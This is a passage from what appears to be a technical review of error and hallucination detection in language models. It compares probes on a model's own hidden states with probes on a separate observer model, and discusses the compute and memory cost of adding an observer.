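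On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no general advantage. One reason is that the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would answer a factual question correctly would therefore be right about Llama roughly 80% of the time, without any information about Llama.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes reading a model's own hidden states now did about 5% better than probes reading the other model's, and the advantage was significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics there was still no advantage. The factual result is good evidence that models hold some private information about their own knowledge, but the choice of questions exaggerates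 its practical value. On these questions the writer is wrong whenever the observer is right, so any sign that the observer would succeed misleads a probe judging the writer's answer.

Other evidence suggests that much of the signal is available outside the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. For checking whether an identifier existed in a database, the gain was at most 0.004, since for one of the two models the identifier alone gave 0.98. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict whether a model would be right before it had stated an answer. A probe on the model's hidden states scored 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words written so far. But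 a fine-tuned language model predicted better than that classifier from the same text, and predictions from the hidden states did not beat it across questions.

Probing an observer's hidden states can work better than asking it for a verdict. *Grounding Probes* asked each observer whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The 14B model reached an AUROC of 0.73, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Probes on the same models scored 0.89. However, the comparison used only one untuned prompt, while the probes were trained on thousands of RAGTruth labels. Some of the gap may come from the probes learning what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported.

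### The cost of a second model

An observer has to process the whole text again, unlike a probe on the writer's own hidden states. In *Grounding Probes*, reprocessing took an average of 60 milliseconds per answer with the 3B observer, about 120 with the 7B and 8B models, and 198 with the 14B. The developer also needs memory for the second model, about 6 gigabytes for a 3B observer and about 28 for a 14B at two bytes per weight.

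If the writer and the observer process the same number of tokens, the observer increases the total arithmetic roughly in proportion to its size relative to the writer. A 3B observer adds about 4% to the work of a 70B writer, and an observer as large as the writer doubles the work. Reading is usually faster than writing the same text, because the observer can process all the tokens at once.

When the source is available, a small observer is often sensible, because going from 3B to 14B more than tripled the time and raised AUROC by only 0.015. A larger observer is easier to justify for answers written from memory. The developer can also fine-tune the observer without affecting what users read. *A Single Direction of Truth* fine-tuned Gemma-2 9B on 1,000 correct story endings and refitted the probe, which raised the F1 score on the contradiction test from 0.75 to 0.89.
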